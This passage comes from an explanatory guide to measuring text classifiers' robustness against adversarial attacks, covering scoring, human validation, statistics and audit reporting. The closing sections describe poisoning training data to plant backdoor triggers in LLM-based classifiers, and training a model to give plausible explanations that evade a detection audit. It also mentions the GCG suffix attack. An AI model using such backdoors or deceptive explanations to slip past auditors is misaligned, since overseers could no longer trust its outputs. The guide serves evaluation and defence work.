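Grammar checkers don't help with reversals either, since "One of the worst films she has made" is grammatical. They also miss errors that people notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool, a popular checker, flagged errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people saw errors in 38.9%. Morris and colleagues prefer automatic checking because grammar follows rules, but removing the grammar check from their strict filter raised the success rate on IMDB only from 13.9% to 15.0%. Removing the threshold for swapped words raised it to 87.1%, so the sentence threshold of 0.98 did very little by itself.

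### The BODEGA score

BODEGA is a framework for testing classifiers that detect misinformation. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, designed it to avoid choosing a similarity threshold. It gives each altered text a score made of three parts:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{flip} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}.$$

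The flip is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences agree in meaning, and character similarity is the edit-distance measure above. Both run from 0 to 1. If a swap flips the answer, BLEURT gives 0.80 and the character similarity is 0.90, the score is

$$1 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72.$$

If the classifier had kept its answer, the score would be 0. The result for an attack is the average score over all the test texts.

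Suppose BLEURT also gave 0.80 to the version with "worst". That version's score would be $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.91 = 0.73$, slightly above the first example, even though the classifier was right to change its answer. BLEURT's training included contradictions, so it may do better than plain cosine similarity here, but it still misses some changes in meaning. In a real case from BODEGA, the input described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film and then claimed it was an American film from 1986. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987, which made a true claim false by altering one character out of more than 250. The result was still among the 20 highest-scoring attacks on that task.

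Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of four tasks, all from one attack on one classifier. They judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) kept the original meaning or changed it only in minor ways. Of the 14 serious changes, eight were in rumours, five were in fact-checking texts and none were in propaganda sentences. Since these were the highest-scoring examples, the rest probably preserve meaning less well.

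Attacks with very different results can also have similar averages. In the contest described below, one team's attack flipped 50% of the fact-checking texts and scored 0.44, while another's flipped 97% of the propaganda sentences and scored 0.45. The first attack made changes that were hard to see, and the second made much larger ones. The three parts are therefore worth reporting separately, as BODEGA does.

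### Attacks on larger models

The four BODEGA tasks are recognising propaganda, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours on social media and identifying news from strongly partisan sources. Each has 400 to 416 texts to attack. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers: a BiLSTM (an older kind of network, trained from scratch), a fine-tuned BERT, and fine-tuned 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's GEMMA language model. The attacks had access to the classifiers' scores and no query limit.

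Each attack ran in two versions. In the untargeted version, any change in the classifier's answer counts, even from wrong to right, so the flip rate differs from the attack success rate defined earlier. The targeted version uses only misinformation that the classifier had flagged, and the attack succeeds only if the classifier no longer flags the altered text.

The abstract reports that attacks on GEMMA were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The figure comes from the targeted fact-checking test and compares the best BODEGA score against each model, so it is a relative difference in scores and does not mean 27% more flips. The other tasks look rather different:

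| Targeted test | Best score against BERT | Best score against GEMMA 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.41 | 0.52 | +27% |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | +13% |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | +6% |
| Partisan news | 0.57 | 0.31 | −46% |

A larger model is clearly not guaranteed to be robust, but the partisan-news result makes it hard to say that larger models are generally more fragile. The researchers also fine-tuned GEMMA with a different method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights at reduced precision, so size was not the only difference. The largest increase was in fact-checking, where high scores are the least reliable evidence that an altered text is valid.

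### The InCrediblAE contest

In 2024 the organisers of CheckThat!, a series of contests on misinformation, invited teams to attack classifiers and then had people judge the results. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contest, called InCrediblAE. The contest used the four BODEGA tasks, with about 400 texts each, and added a fifth on COVID-19 misinformation, with 595 texts.

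Teams could practise on a BiLSTM and a fine-tuned BERT. The organisers revealed the third classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attack, only a week before the deadline. They had fine-tuned it, attacked it on its own training texts, and trained it again with the successful attacks included. All three classifiers returned scores, and teams could query them without limit.

Six teams entered, and the organisers ranked them by their average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and classifier. They then randomly sampled 100 of each team's successful attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. Judges saw each altered text with its original and decided whether the alteration preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. The semantic similarity in the table is the average BLEURT score for the same task and classifier.

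| Team | Main changes | Average BODEGA score | Semantic similarity | Judged to preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Word swaps from several combined attacks | 0.75 | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words swapped or deleted with a language model's help | 0.71 | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters and split words | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps suggested by a language model | 0.48 | 0.68 | 14% |
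| MMU_NLP | Lookalike characters and word swaps | 0.38 | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 0.35 | 0.89 | 99% |

The two teams at the top of the automatic ranking came last with the judges, and the two at the bottom came first. BLEURT gave TextTrojaners a higher average than MMU_NLP, although the judges accepted only 7 of TextTrojaners' texts and 96 of MMU_NLP's. The automatic score also rewarded changing the classifier's decision, which the judges ignored. SINAI changed it for only 50% of these texts and MMU_NLP for 68%, while the other four teams changed it for practically all of them.

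In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, the TextTrojaners team (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the judges found 63 of its 100 texts changed in meaning and 30 senseless. Its language model chose words that fit the context, and such words can include the opposite of the original. The team also suspects that deleting words broke many sentences. The organisers found that OpenFact had often changed times and places.

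Across all six teams, the judges accepted 289 of the 600 texts, or 48%. The other 311 were changed or senseless, but the paper does not give separate counts. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 preserved, 246 changed and 116 senseless. These add up to 680 rather than 600, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

The 48% should not be applied to other tasks, because the organisers chose fact-checking as the task where small edits matter most. The judges also assessed whether the meaning had changed, not whether the correct label had, so some of the 311 may still be genuine failures. For example, changing an irrelevant date in the evidence alters its meaning but not whether the claim is true.

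Two judges often disagreed even with the original in front of them. Their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0.52 would result, for example, if they agreed on 71% of the texts when chance alone would give 40%. That is a moderate level, and it means that a single judge's verdict on a single text is not worth much.

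### A procedure for human checking

For a test of the film-review classifier, the analyst could organise the checking like this:

1. Take every altered text that flipped the label or, if there are too many, a random sample of at least 100. Add the same number of unaltered reviews.
2. Shuffle them and hide which ones are altered, what the classifier answered and what the original label was. No judge should see two versions of the same review.
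3. Have two people independently label each text as positive, negative, unclear or senseless.
4. Where they differ, send the text to a third person who does not know the first two answers. If all three differ, treat the text as unclear.
5. Count a flip as a failure only if the final answer matches the original label.
6. If the claim also requires the meaning to stay the same, show the judges each pair afterwards and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning.
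7. Report the number of texts in each category, the kappa of the first two judges, and the results for the unaltered reviews.

Testers need the unaltered reviews because people don't always agree with the official labels. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the correct label to 71.86% of all altered texts, and the researchers conclude that the other 28.14% had changed class. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the original texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

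The wording of the question in step 6 also matters. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes to any two sentences that differ by a word or two. The researchers instead ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, and they require an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

The InCrediblAE organisers allowed about an hour for 100 pairs. At that pace, two people could label 100 altered and 100 original reviews in two hours each. If 80 of the 100 altered reviews keep their label, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

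This procedure finds invalid flips but misses valid ones that a strict filter blocked. The analyst can look for those by rerunning the search on a small set of reviews with a looser filter and sending the new flips to the same judges. If the judges give most of these altered reviews their original label, the first filter was too strict.

Whether an altered text looks suspicious is a separate question, and *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) treats it as one. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people thought that 60% of the altered texts came from a computer, compared with 21% of the originals. A scam message that looks odd may get past the filter without convincing the reader. But a classifier that sorts customer comments still needs to label an odd sentence correctly when the opinion in it is clear.

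A language model could label the texts faster, and a good one would surely detect "worst", but it would be another text classifier and might share weaknesses with the one under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that language models are unreliable judges of whether attacks on other models have produced harmful answers. Although that is a different task, the warning is reason enough to compare a model's labels with people's labels on a sample before relying on them.

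### Who should judge

The creators of an attack benefit when judges accept its texts. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, judges rated the similarity of altered film reviews to the originals at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues, who had no part in TextFooler, got an average of 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, which corresponds to 0.59. Independence is only one possible reason for the gap, because the studies also asked different questions, one about similarity and the other about meaning, and the attacks had fooled different classifiers. The original study had only two participants, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, and most of the other attack papers they list had fewer than ten or none.

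InCrediblAE used six participants and six organisers as judges. Each text went to one participant and one organiser, and another organiser settled disagreements. Participants had an interest in the outcome, because the organisers ranked the teams by the number of texts that preserved the meaning. The overview does not say whether participants could judge their own team's texts. A participant could not normally outvote two organisers, which limited the effect of any bias. But if all three judges chose different categories, the answer with the highest stated confidence won, so a participant could still decide the result.

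The judges were not blind in the sense of step 2. They saw both versions with the differences highlighted, and every pair was a successful attack, so a participant might well have recognised a rival's method from the lookalike letters. But the results don't look like simple favouritism, since scores for the participants' own entries went as low as 7%.

In a commercial test, the vendor gains when judges reject failures and the analyst may gain when they accept them, so neither should supply the judges if there is money to hire someone else. Otherwise, one judge from each side and a neutral third is a tolerable substitute. Blind labelling helps in either case, because judges who see only a film review, and don't know whether it was altered or what the classifier said, can't tell which answer would favour which side.

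## Turning the counts into a claim others can check

Suppose the cinema chain's analyst sent 400 English film reviews to version 3 of the classifier, which labelled 368 of them correctly. The search changed the classifier's label on 140 of those 368, and the changes persisted when the analyst resent the texts to rule out run-to-run noise. The judges accepted 84 of the 140 altered reviews as valid because their meaning and correct label had not changed. The analyst was testing the claim that the classifier still labels at least 70% of such reviews correctly after the search.

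### From counts to rates

Clean accuracy is 368/400, or 92.0%. The attack success rate before and after the judges' work is

$$\frac{140}{368} = 38.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{84}{368} = 22.8\%.$$

Robust accuracy, which counts all 400 reviews, is

$$\frac{368 - 84}{400} = \frac{284}{400} = 71.0\%.$$

Without the judges, robust accuracy would have been 57.0%, and the analyst would have reported that the vendor's claim was false.

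Another 400 reviews would give somewhat different rates, so each rate needs an interval. For $k$ cases out of $n$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{\tfrac{k(n-k)}{n} + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $k = 84$ and $n = 368$, the interval is $(85.9 \pm 15.9)/371.8$, or about 18.8% to 27.4%. The uncorrected rate of 38.0% has an interval of about 33.2% to 43.1%. If the analyst repeated the test many times on fresh reviews, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate this search would reach on an unlimited supply of such reviews.

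The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same interval here, 18.5% to 27.1%, but it fails on small samples and extreme rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the interval shrinks to zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, as if the result were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

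Measured robust accuracy is 71.0%, with a Wilson interval from 66.4% to 75.2%. The claimed 70% lies inside that interval, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Shrinking the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 7,900 reviews. If the vendor had claimed 65%, 400 reviews would have been enough to support the claim against this search.

### Why 22.8% is a lower bound

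The 228 reviews on which the search found no flip may still have failing versions that it never tried. The 56 reviews whose altered versions the judges rejected may also have some, because the search stopped at the first flip. The analyst can resume the search on those 56 with any calls left in each review's budget.

The analyst can therefore say with good confidence that at least 18.8% of such reviews have a valid failing version. It would be wrong to say that at most 27.4% do, because the upper end of the interval limits only what this particular search would find on more reviews.

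The lower end still depends on the judges, and the interval doesn't account for their mistakes. Suppose a third reader cast the deciding vote on 10 of the 84 accepted reviews and on 8 of the 56 rejected ones. Reversing the 10 acceptances would leave 74 valid failures, or 20.1%, while reversing the 8 rejections would give 92, or 25.0%. The analyst should report this range next to the interval.

### When the search finds nothing

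If the search had flipped none of the 368 reviews, the attack success rate would be 0%, but the analyst could not conclude that it would never succeed. If the search succeeds on a share $r$ of such reviews, the chance of no successes in 368 is $(1-r)^{368}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/368} \approx 0.8\%.$$

A quick approximation of the upper limit is $3/n$. The Wilson formula gives a higher limit, 1.0%, because it allows for error in both directions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a 2026 study of advice from language models, reports its zeros this way, giving an upper limit of 5.6% for a failure that occurred in none of 65 cases.

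The 0.8% bound applies only to this search, with its 500 calls and its list of synonyms, on reviews drawn in the same way. A search with a bug would also find nothing in 368 reviews, and the formula would give the same bound. The 368 zeros give no statistical guarantee about the success rate of a label-only search, or of this search on phone reviews.

### How many texts are enough

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin requires about four times as many texts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates the sample sizes for text classifiers. For a rate near 80% or 20%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 245 texts and a margin of 2.5 points requires 983. For a rate near 90% or 10%, the sample sizes are 145 and 562.

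Each measure is calculated only from the texts that enter it. The attack success rate in the example uses 368 reviews, not 400, and a false accusation rate uses only the human texts. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of human texts, a tester needs 598 human texts with no false flags. With one false flag, the tester would need roughly 950.

All of these calculations assume that the texts are independent. Reviews by the same critic share vocabulary and habits, so if the classifier misreads one, it is more likely to misread the next. Anglin corrects for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect,

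$$1 + \rho(B-1),$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per author and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within an author, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical results. Suppose the 368 reviews came from eight critics who wrote 46 each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.5, so the 368 reviews carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. A further correction for having only eight critics reduces this to 46, and the interval around 22.8% widens to between 13% and 37%. With one review from each of 368 critics, no correction would be necessary, so it is better to collect texts from many authors than many texts from a few.

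The same problem arises when an analyst sends several paraphrases of one review and counts each as a separate test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids it by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two classifiers

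Suppose the chain also tests a rival product on the same 400 reviews, and it withstands the search on 304 of them, or 76.0%. Its interval runs from 71.6% to 79.9% and overlaps the first classifier's interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that a model with a higher score may not be better if the intervals overlap. The warning is sensible, but when both models are tested on the same texts, overlap alone doesn't show whether one is better. Some reviews are hard for every classifier, and comparing the models review by review removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

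| | Rival withstands | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 withstands | 264 | 20 |
| Version 3 fails | 40 | 76 |

Only the 60 reviews on which the classifiers differ carry information about which is better. If the two were equally robust, each of the 60 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would be

$$2\sum_{k=40}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx 1.3\%.$$

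This is the exact McNemar test. The difference is 5.0 points in the rival's favour, with an interval of 1.2 to 8.8 points. The interval uses the Bonett–Price method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for paired yes-or-no results. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have given an interval of −1.1 to 11.1 points, which might have led the chain to conclude that the products were equally good. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison of a language model with its optimised version.

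For this comparison, the analyst must run the same search from scratch on both classifiers, with the same budget. If the analyst searched for failures only on version 3 and then sent the resulting texts to the rival, the rival would look more robust than it is, because nobody would have searched for its own weak points.

### Several attacks at once

An analyst who runs several attacks on one classifier should count the texts on which at least one attack succeeded. Suppose a score-based search validly succeeds on 60 reviews and a label-only search on 50, with 26 reviews in both groups. The combined total is 60 + 50 − 26 = 84. Averaging the two success rates would understate what an attacker who tries both can do. If the plan names the combined rate as the main result, that rate is a single measurement, so its interval needs no correction for the number of attacks.

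Comparing two classifiers under each attack separately requires a correction, such as Holm's method, because each extra comparison raises the risk of a chance difference being mistaken for a real one. The analyst sorts the p-values (probabilities like the 1.3% above) from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 1% (5%/5), the next below 1.25% (5%/4), and so on, and the analyst stops at the first that is not below its limit. Suppose the five are 0.4%, 1.3%, 3%, 20% and 60%. The first passes but the second does not, so only one attack shows a reliable difference.

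The correction has to include every comparison the analyst made, even those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied it to a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores and could not pair the answers, so three is an upper limit, but the example shows that even 14,042 questions may be too few to distinguish models a point apart.

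### Claims that two models are equally good

A vendor that retrains its classifier may say that version 4 is "as robust as" version 3. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence for this, because a test on only ten reviews would hardly ever find one even if the versions did differ. The vendor should first state a margin, the largest difference it considers unimportant, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

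In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (August 2026), Singh examined how often published evidence meets this standard. Compressed models are copies of language models made cheaper to run, usually by storing their weights with less precision. Developers often describe them as practically as accurate as the originals. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons in which a compressed model and its original answered the same questions. With a margin of 2 percentage points, about 71% of the comparisons could establish neither that the models were equivalent nor that they differed. Many used small sets of questions, such as a single subject from a larger exam, so this result doesn't mean that 71% of compression claims lack support.

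Singh also audited 16 explicit claims of equivalence from papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Five came with too little information to assess. Of the other 11, only one rested on fewer questions than a 2-point margin requires, and even that finding depends on an assumed rate of disagreement between the models. A more basic problem was that none of the 16 sources had stated a margin in advance or released the answers to individual questions for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

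Singh's formula also gives a sample size for text classifiers. If two versions differ in correctness on a share $p_d$ of the texts and the margin is $m$, the number of texts needed is at least

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d.$$

This gives the test an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the two versions are equally accurate. For versions that differ on 15% of reviews, as the two products above do, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,320 reviews. Any real difference in accuracy raises that number.

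### Errors that cost more than others

Equal totals can hide large changes. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two had got different questions right. This can matter a great deal if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a university tests two versions of a detector on 200 human and 200 machine-written essays:

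| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |
| Machine-written essays missed | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |

Accuracy hasn't changed, but version 4 wrongly flags five times as many honest students. If the university considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed essay, the weighted error total rises from 68 to 212. Whoever will use the classifier should choose such a weight before seeing the results, or set a cap on false accusations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool, where one business may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about not letting weak ones through.

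Attack results also need splitting by category. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) found that robustness varied considerably between categories within the same task. In the film-review test, the 84 failures might consist of 64 of the 180 correctly labelled negative reviews and 20 of the 188 positive ones, or 35.6% and 10.6%. A chain that uses the classifier to find complaints should worry about the first figure, which is well above the overall 22.8%. Someone attacking a spam filter wants only to get spam labelled as legitimate, so the main result should be the share of spam that gets through.

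### What the report should contain

A stranger should be able to redo the calculations from the report and, if the classifier is still available, repeat the test. For the film-review classifier, the contents could look like this:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The exact wording, the 70% threshold and where the vendor advertised it |
| Independence and funding | Who chose the analyst, who paid, how much, and any ties to the vendor or its rivals |
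| Access | An ordinary customer account, with scores to two decimal places |
| Model identity | Version 3, the dates, the threshold, and the results for the control texts |
| Test texts | 400 reviews, where they came from, how the analyst drew them, the number of authors, and who labelled them |
| Search | The methods, allowed swaps, filters, 500-call budget, and success rate on a model known to be fragile |
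| Validity checks | The judges' instructions, their agreement, and the verdict on each of the 140 flips |
| Raw outputs | Every text sent, every response and the program that did the scoring |
| Deviations | Each departure from the dated plan, with its reason and its effect on the result |
| Developer's reply | The full text, with the analyst's answer to any factual dispute |
| Expiry | The result lapses with a new version or threshold, a change in the control texts' answers beyond normal noise, or after 12 months |

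ISED's guide asks for several of the same things, including the purpose, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Many published evaluations leave them out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies' reports on their most advanced models often omit details of outside evaluators' methods, and sometimes don't name the evaluators. For *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two outside coders read 41 documents about AI evaluations. Only 13% reported how much effort the evaluators had put into drawing out the model's abilities, which is the counterpart of a query budget. The 13% is approximate because the coders often disagreed about when an item applied.

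Publishing the raw outputs is useful because scoring can go wrong too. In one of Singh's tests, a language model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when a different rule extracted the final answer from the same output. A text classifier returns a plain label, but a scoring program could still distort the results, for example by counting a timed-out call as "negative". With the raw outputs, a reader can find the mistake without paying for new queries.

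An expiry condition is less common, but hosted classifiers need one. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that companies frequently update systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. A buyer who reads in December that version 3 withstood a search in March should be able to see at once whether the finding still applies. The twelve-month period is a judgement, and a spam filter whose opponents change tactics every week would need a much shorter one.

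If the analyst has to withhold something, the report should name what is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators also state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. This tells readers whether the report leaves out something minor, such as an account number, or something that could change the conclusions, such as a set of failures.

### Releasing the failures

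The 84 failing reviews are the strongest evidence in the report because anyone with access to the classifier can rerun them, but the vendor can also train on them. If the next version fails on only 2 of the 84 but the same search still succeeds on 21% of fresh reviews, the vendor has mostly fixed those examples rather than the underlying weakness.

The search program and its settings are more useful to later testers than the examples, because anyone with new reviews can run the program to generate new failures. When an analyst publishes only some of the failures, a random selection is better than the most striking ones, which would make the attack look cleaner than it was.

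ISED's guide recommends withholding part of a test set and using a model's performance on that part to check whether the published part has leaked into training. If a rival's classifier later does much better on the published reviews than on equally difficult withheld ones, its developer has probably trained on the published reviews. The check doesn't work on the vendor under test, which received all the reviews, including the withheld ones, through its own endpoint. The guide doesn't settle how much to withhold, but says that only a large share would help much, because developers can generate more training texts from the published ones.

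Angulo and colleagues describe five ways a model can gain an unfair advantage on a test, and hiding the test items prevents only one of them. Even if the 400 reviews are hidden, a vendor can still train on others from the same website.

When disclosing failures could do harm, who sees them matters more than how many are shared. The guide distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For a scam filter, an outside reviewer could confidentially inspect the messages that got past it before the analyst's deadline for releasing them to the public.

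### Wording the conclusion

The vendor might summarise the test like this:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our classifier is 71% robust against attack.

The test did not confirm this, since the interval extends down to 66.4%. "Against attack" also covers attacks that nobody ran, and without a version or a date, people could keep quoting the sentence after the model has been replaced. A competitor could be just as misleading by writing that "hackers fool the classifier four times in ten". That figure includes the 56 altered reviews that the judges rejected. Readers could also take it to mean that four in ten single attempts succeed, when the search could make up to 500 calls for each review.

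The word "robust" is ambiguous. Levy and colleagues distinguish whether any allowed change makes a classifier fail from how likely a random allowed change is to do so. A vendor could call a classifier 99% robust against random changes even if a patient attacker could defeat it on every review.

A better conclusion takes more words:

> In March, version 3 of the classifier correctly labelled 368 of 400 English film reviews of up to 300 words (92.0%; 95% interval 88.9% to 94.3%). We then searched for failures by replacing up to three words per review with synonyms, using at most 500 classifier calls per review. For 84 of the 368 reviews (22.8%; 18.8% to 27.4%), we found a version that the classifier got wrong and that independent judges considered valid. Robust accuracy against this search was 71.0% (66.4% to 75.2%), which neither confirms nor refutes the vendor's claim of at least 70%. A stronger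 search could find more failures.

A one-sentence summary for a buyer could read: "A search of up to 500 calls per review found valid failures for 84 of the 368 film reviews that version 3 had labelled correctly in March."

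## What query access cannot establish

In the film-review test, the search found no flip on 228 of the 368 reviews that version 3 had labelled correctly. A tester with the weights might have found flips on some of those 228. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs miss failures, cannot tell what causes the ones they find, and cannot inspect the training data. They want auditors to have the weights and "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

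The paper is mostly about large general-purpose models, and its argument applies to text classifiers only in part.

### How much gradients add

Gradient attacks on images rely on tiny changes to pixels, but text can't be changed in such small steps, so attacks on text use gradients to guess which changes are worth trying. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran one such attack, GCG, on fine-tuned classifiers of spam, film reviews and other texts. The attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

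The added tokens are usually gibberish, and Casper and colleagues point out that a person or a query search would be very unlikely to find such strings. The cinema chain can ignore them because the claim it is testing covers only synonyms, but a spammer can add anything to the end of a message.

Casper and colleagues also concede that some query attacks on language models are competitive. Luo and Zhao (2026), in *WADBERT*, provide a rare comparison on one classifier. They built a BERT-based model that labels HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to websites, as harmless or malicious. They then ran four query-only attacks and one gradient-based attack, A2T-MLM, on two public collections of requests.

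| Attack | Access | Success, CSIC2010 | Success, SR-BH2020 | Share of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Queries | 15.8% | 18.6% | 7.1% and 2.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Queries | 16.6% | 26.5% | 8.3% and 2.7% |
| BAE-R | Queries | 20.7% | 22.9% | 8.3% and 2.5% |
| CLARE | Queries | 24.5% | 31.3% | 36.8% and 28.5% |
| A2T-MLM | Gradients | 35.1% | 36.3% | 10.8% and 4.4% |

The gradient attack, A2T-MLM, beat the best query attack by 10.6 percentage points on the first collection and 5.0 on the second. Gradients may not explain the whole gap, because A2T-MLM uses them only to decide which words to change first, and the attacks also differ in how they choose new words and how many they change.

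The table also lists results for each query attack separately. If the four attacks fooled the classifier on different requests, together they could have succeeded on as many as 77.7% of the requests in CSIC2010, far more than A2T-MLM. The similarity scores that Luo and Zhao report also do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still malicious. Some of the counted successes may be attacks that no longer work, which the classifier was right to let through.

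On ordinary reviews, gradients sometimes can improve an attack's success rate only slightly. The query search of Belde and colleagues succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews and 97% of Yelp reviews, so a gradient attack under the same rules could gain at most two or three percentage points. In the study of twenty Hugging Face classifiers, the gradient-based HotFlip was not among the two most successful attacks. There is therefore little evidence that gradients give a large advantage on word swaps, at least to analysts who can run several query attacks.

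Having the weights doesn't end the search either. Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rate rose smoothly as they gave it more computation. With the computation they allowed for film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against their smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The result for the largest model covers only one attack with one amount of computation.

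### Hidden triggers

The argument for deeper access is much stronger when someone has tampered with the training data. An attacker can add a trigger, such as a rare word or a fixed sentence, to some training texts and give them all the same label. The classifier then learns its normal task along with a hidden rule, called a backdoor, to assign that label to any text containing the trigger.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, planted backdoors in classifiers built from two language models, Qwen and Mistral. In one example, the attacker wants the classifier to label the negative review "i had to look away – this was god awful" as positive when it contains the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The classifiers were 84.0% to 96.8% accurate on clean texts, depending on the task and trigger. When the trigger was present, they gave the attacker's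 label at least 98.7% of the time.

An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 genuine reviews. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 reviews contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 1\%.$$

A tester would need about 300,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Even then, a single mislabelled review would look like any other mistake, because the classifier gets 8% of reviews wrong.

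A deliberate search works better against the simplest triggers. The analyst could insert each of the 30,000 words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary into ten negative reviews. That takes 300,000 calls, or $300 at the hypothetical price of $1 per thousand, and would probably expose a trigger like "cf". But there are about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible sequences of five entries from that vocabulary. Unless part of the trigger phrase already affects the score, the analyst can't tell whether a guess is close.

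Triggers would be easier to find with access to the training data. Liu and Zou poisoned 10% of their training texts, so a set of about 8,000 film-review sentences would contain roughly 800 with a trigger. A tester could expose the triggers by counting which unusual words or phrases nearly always come with the same label. This check could miss the work of a careful attacker, who would poison fewer texts and vary the wording, but queries cannot replace it.

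### Looking for triggers through explanations

Liu and Zou also tried to detect triggered texts through queries alone, using classifiers that can explain their answers. In their audit, Groundedness Drift, the auditor asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the text. The idea is that a trigger changes the label but gives the classifier no matching evidence to cite. The auditor sets the threshold using 256 clean texts, aiming to flag at most 5% of clean texts.

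The audit worked well against attackers who had not prepared for it. On film reviews, question types and toxic comments, at most 1.9% of triggered texts received the attacker's label and passed the audit. News topics were harder, and one trigger, a natural-sounding sentence about buying something from a store with friends, got 50.3% of texts past the audit on Qwen but only 1.0% on Mistral.

Liu and Zou then trained Qwen to give plausible explanations for its triggered answers on news. Even with a looser limit of 10% false alarms, 69% to 92% of triggered texts went undetected. A more elaborate audit, which uses up to 12 calls per text, asks the classifier to quote its evidence and then to label the quotes and other parts of the text separately. This audit still missed 46% to 63% of triggered texts. Liu and Zou consider it good enough to help human reviewers choose what to read, but too weak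 for automatic blocking.

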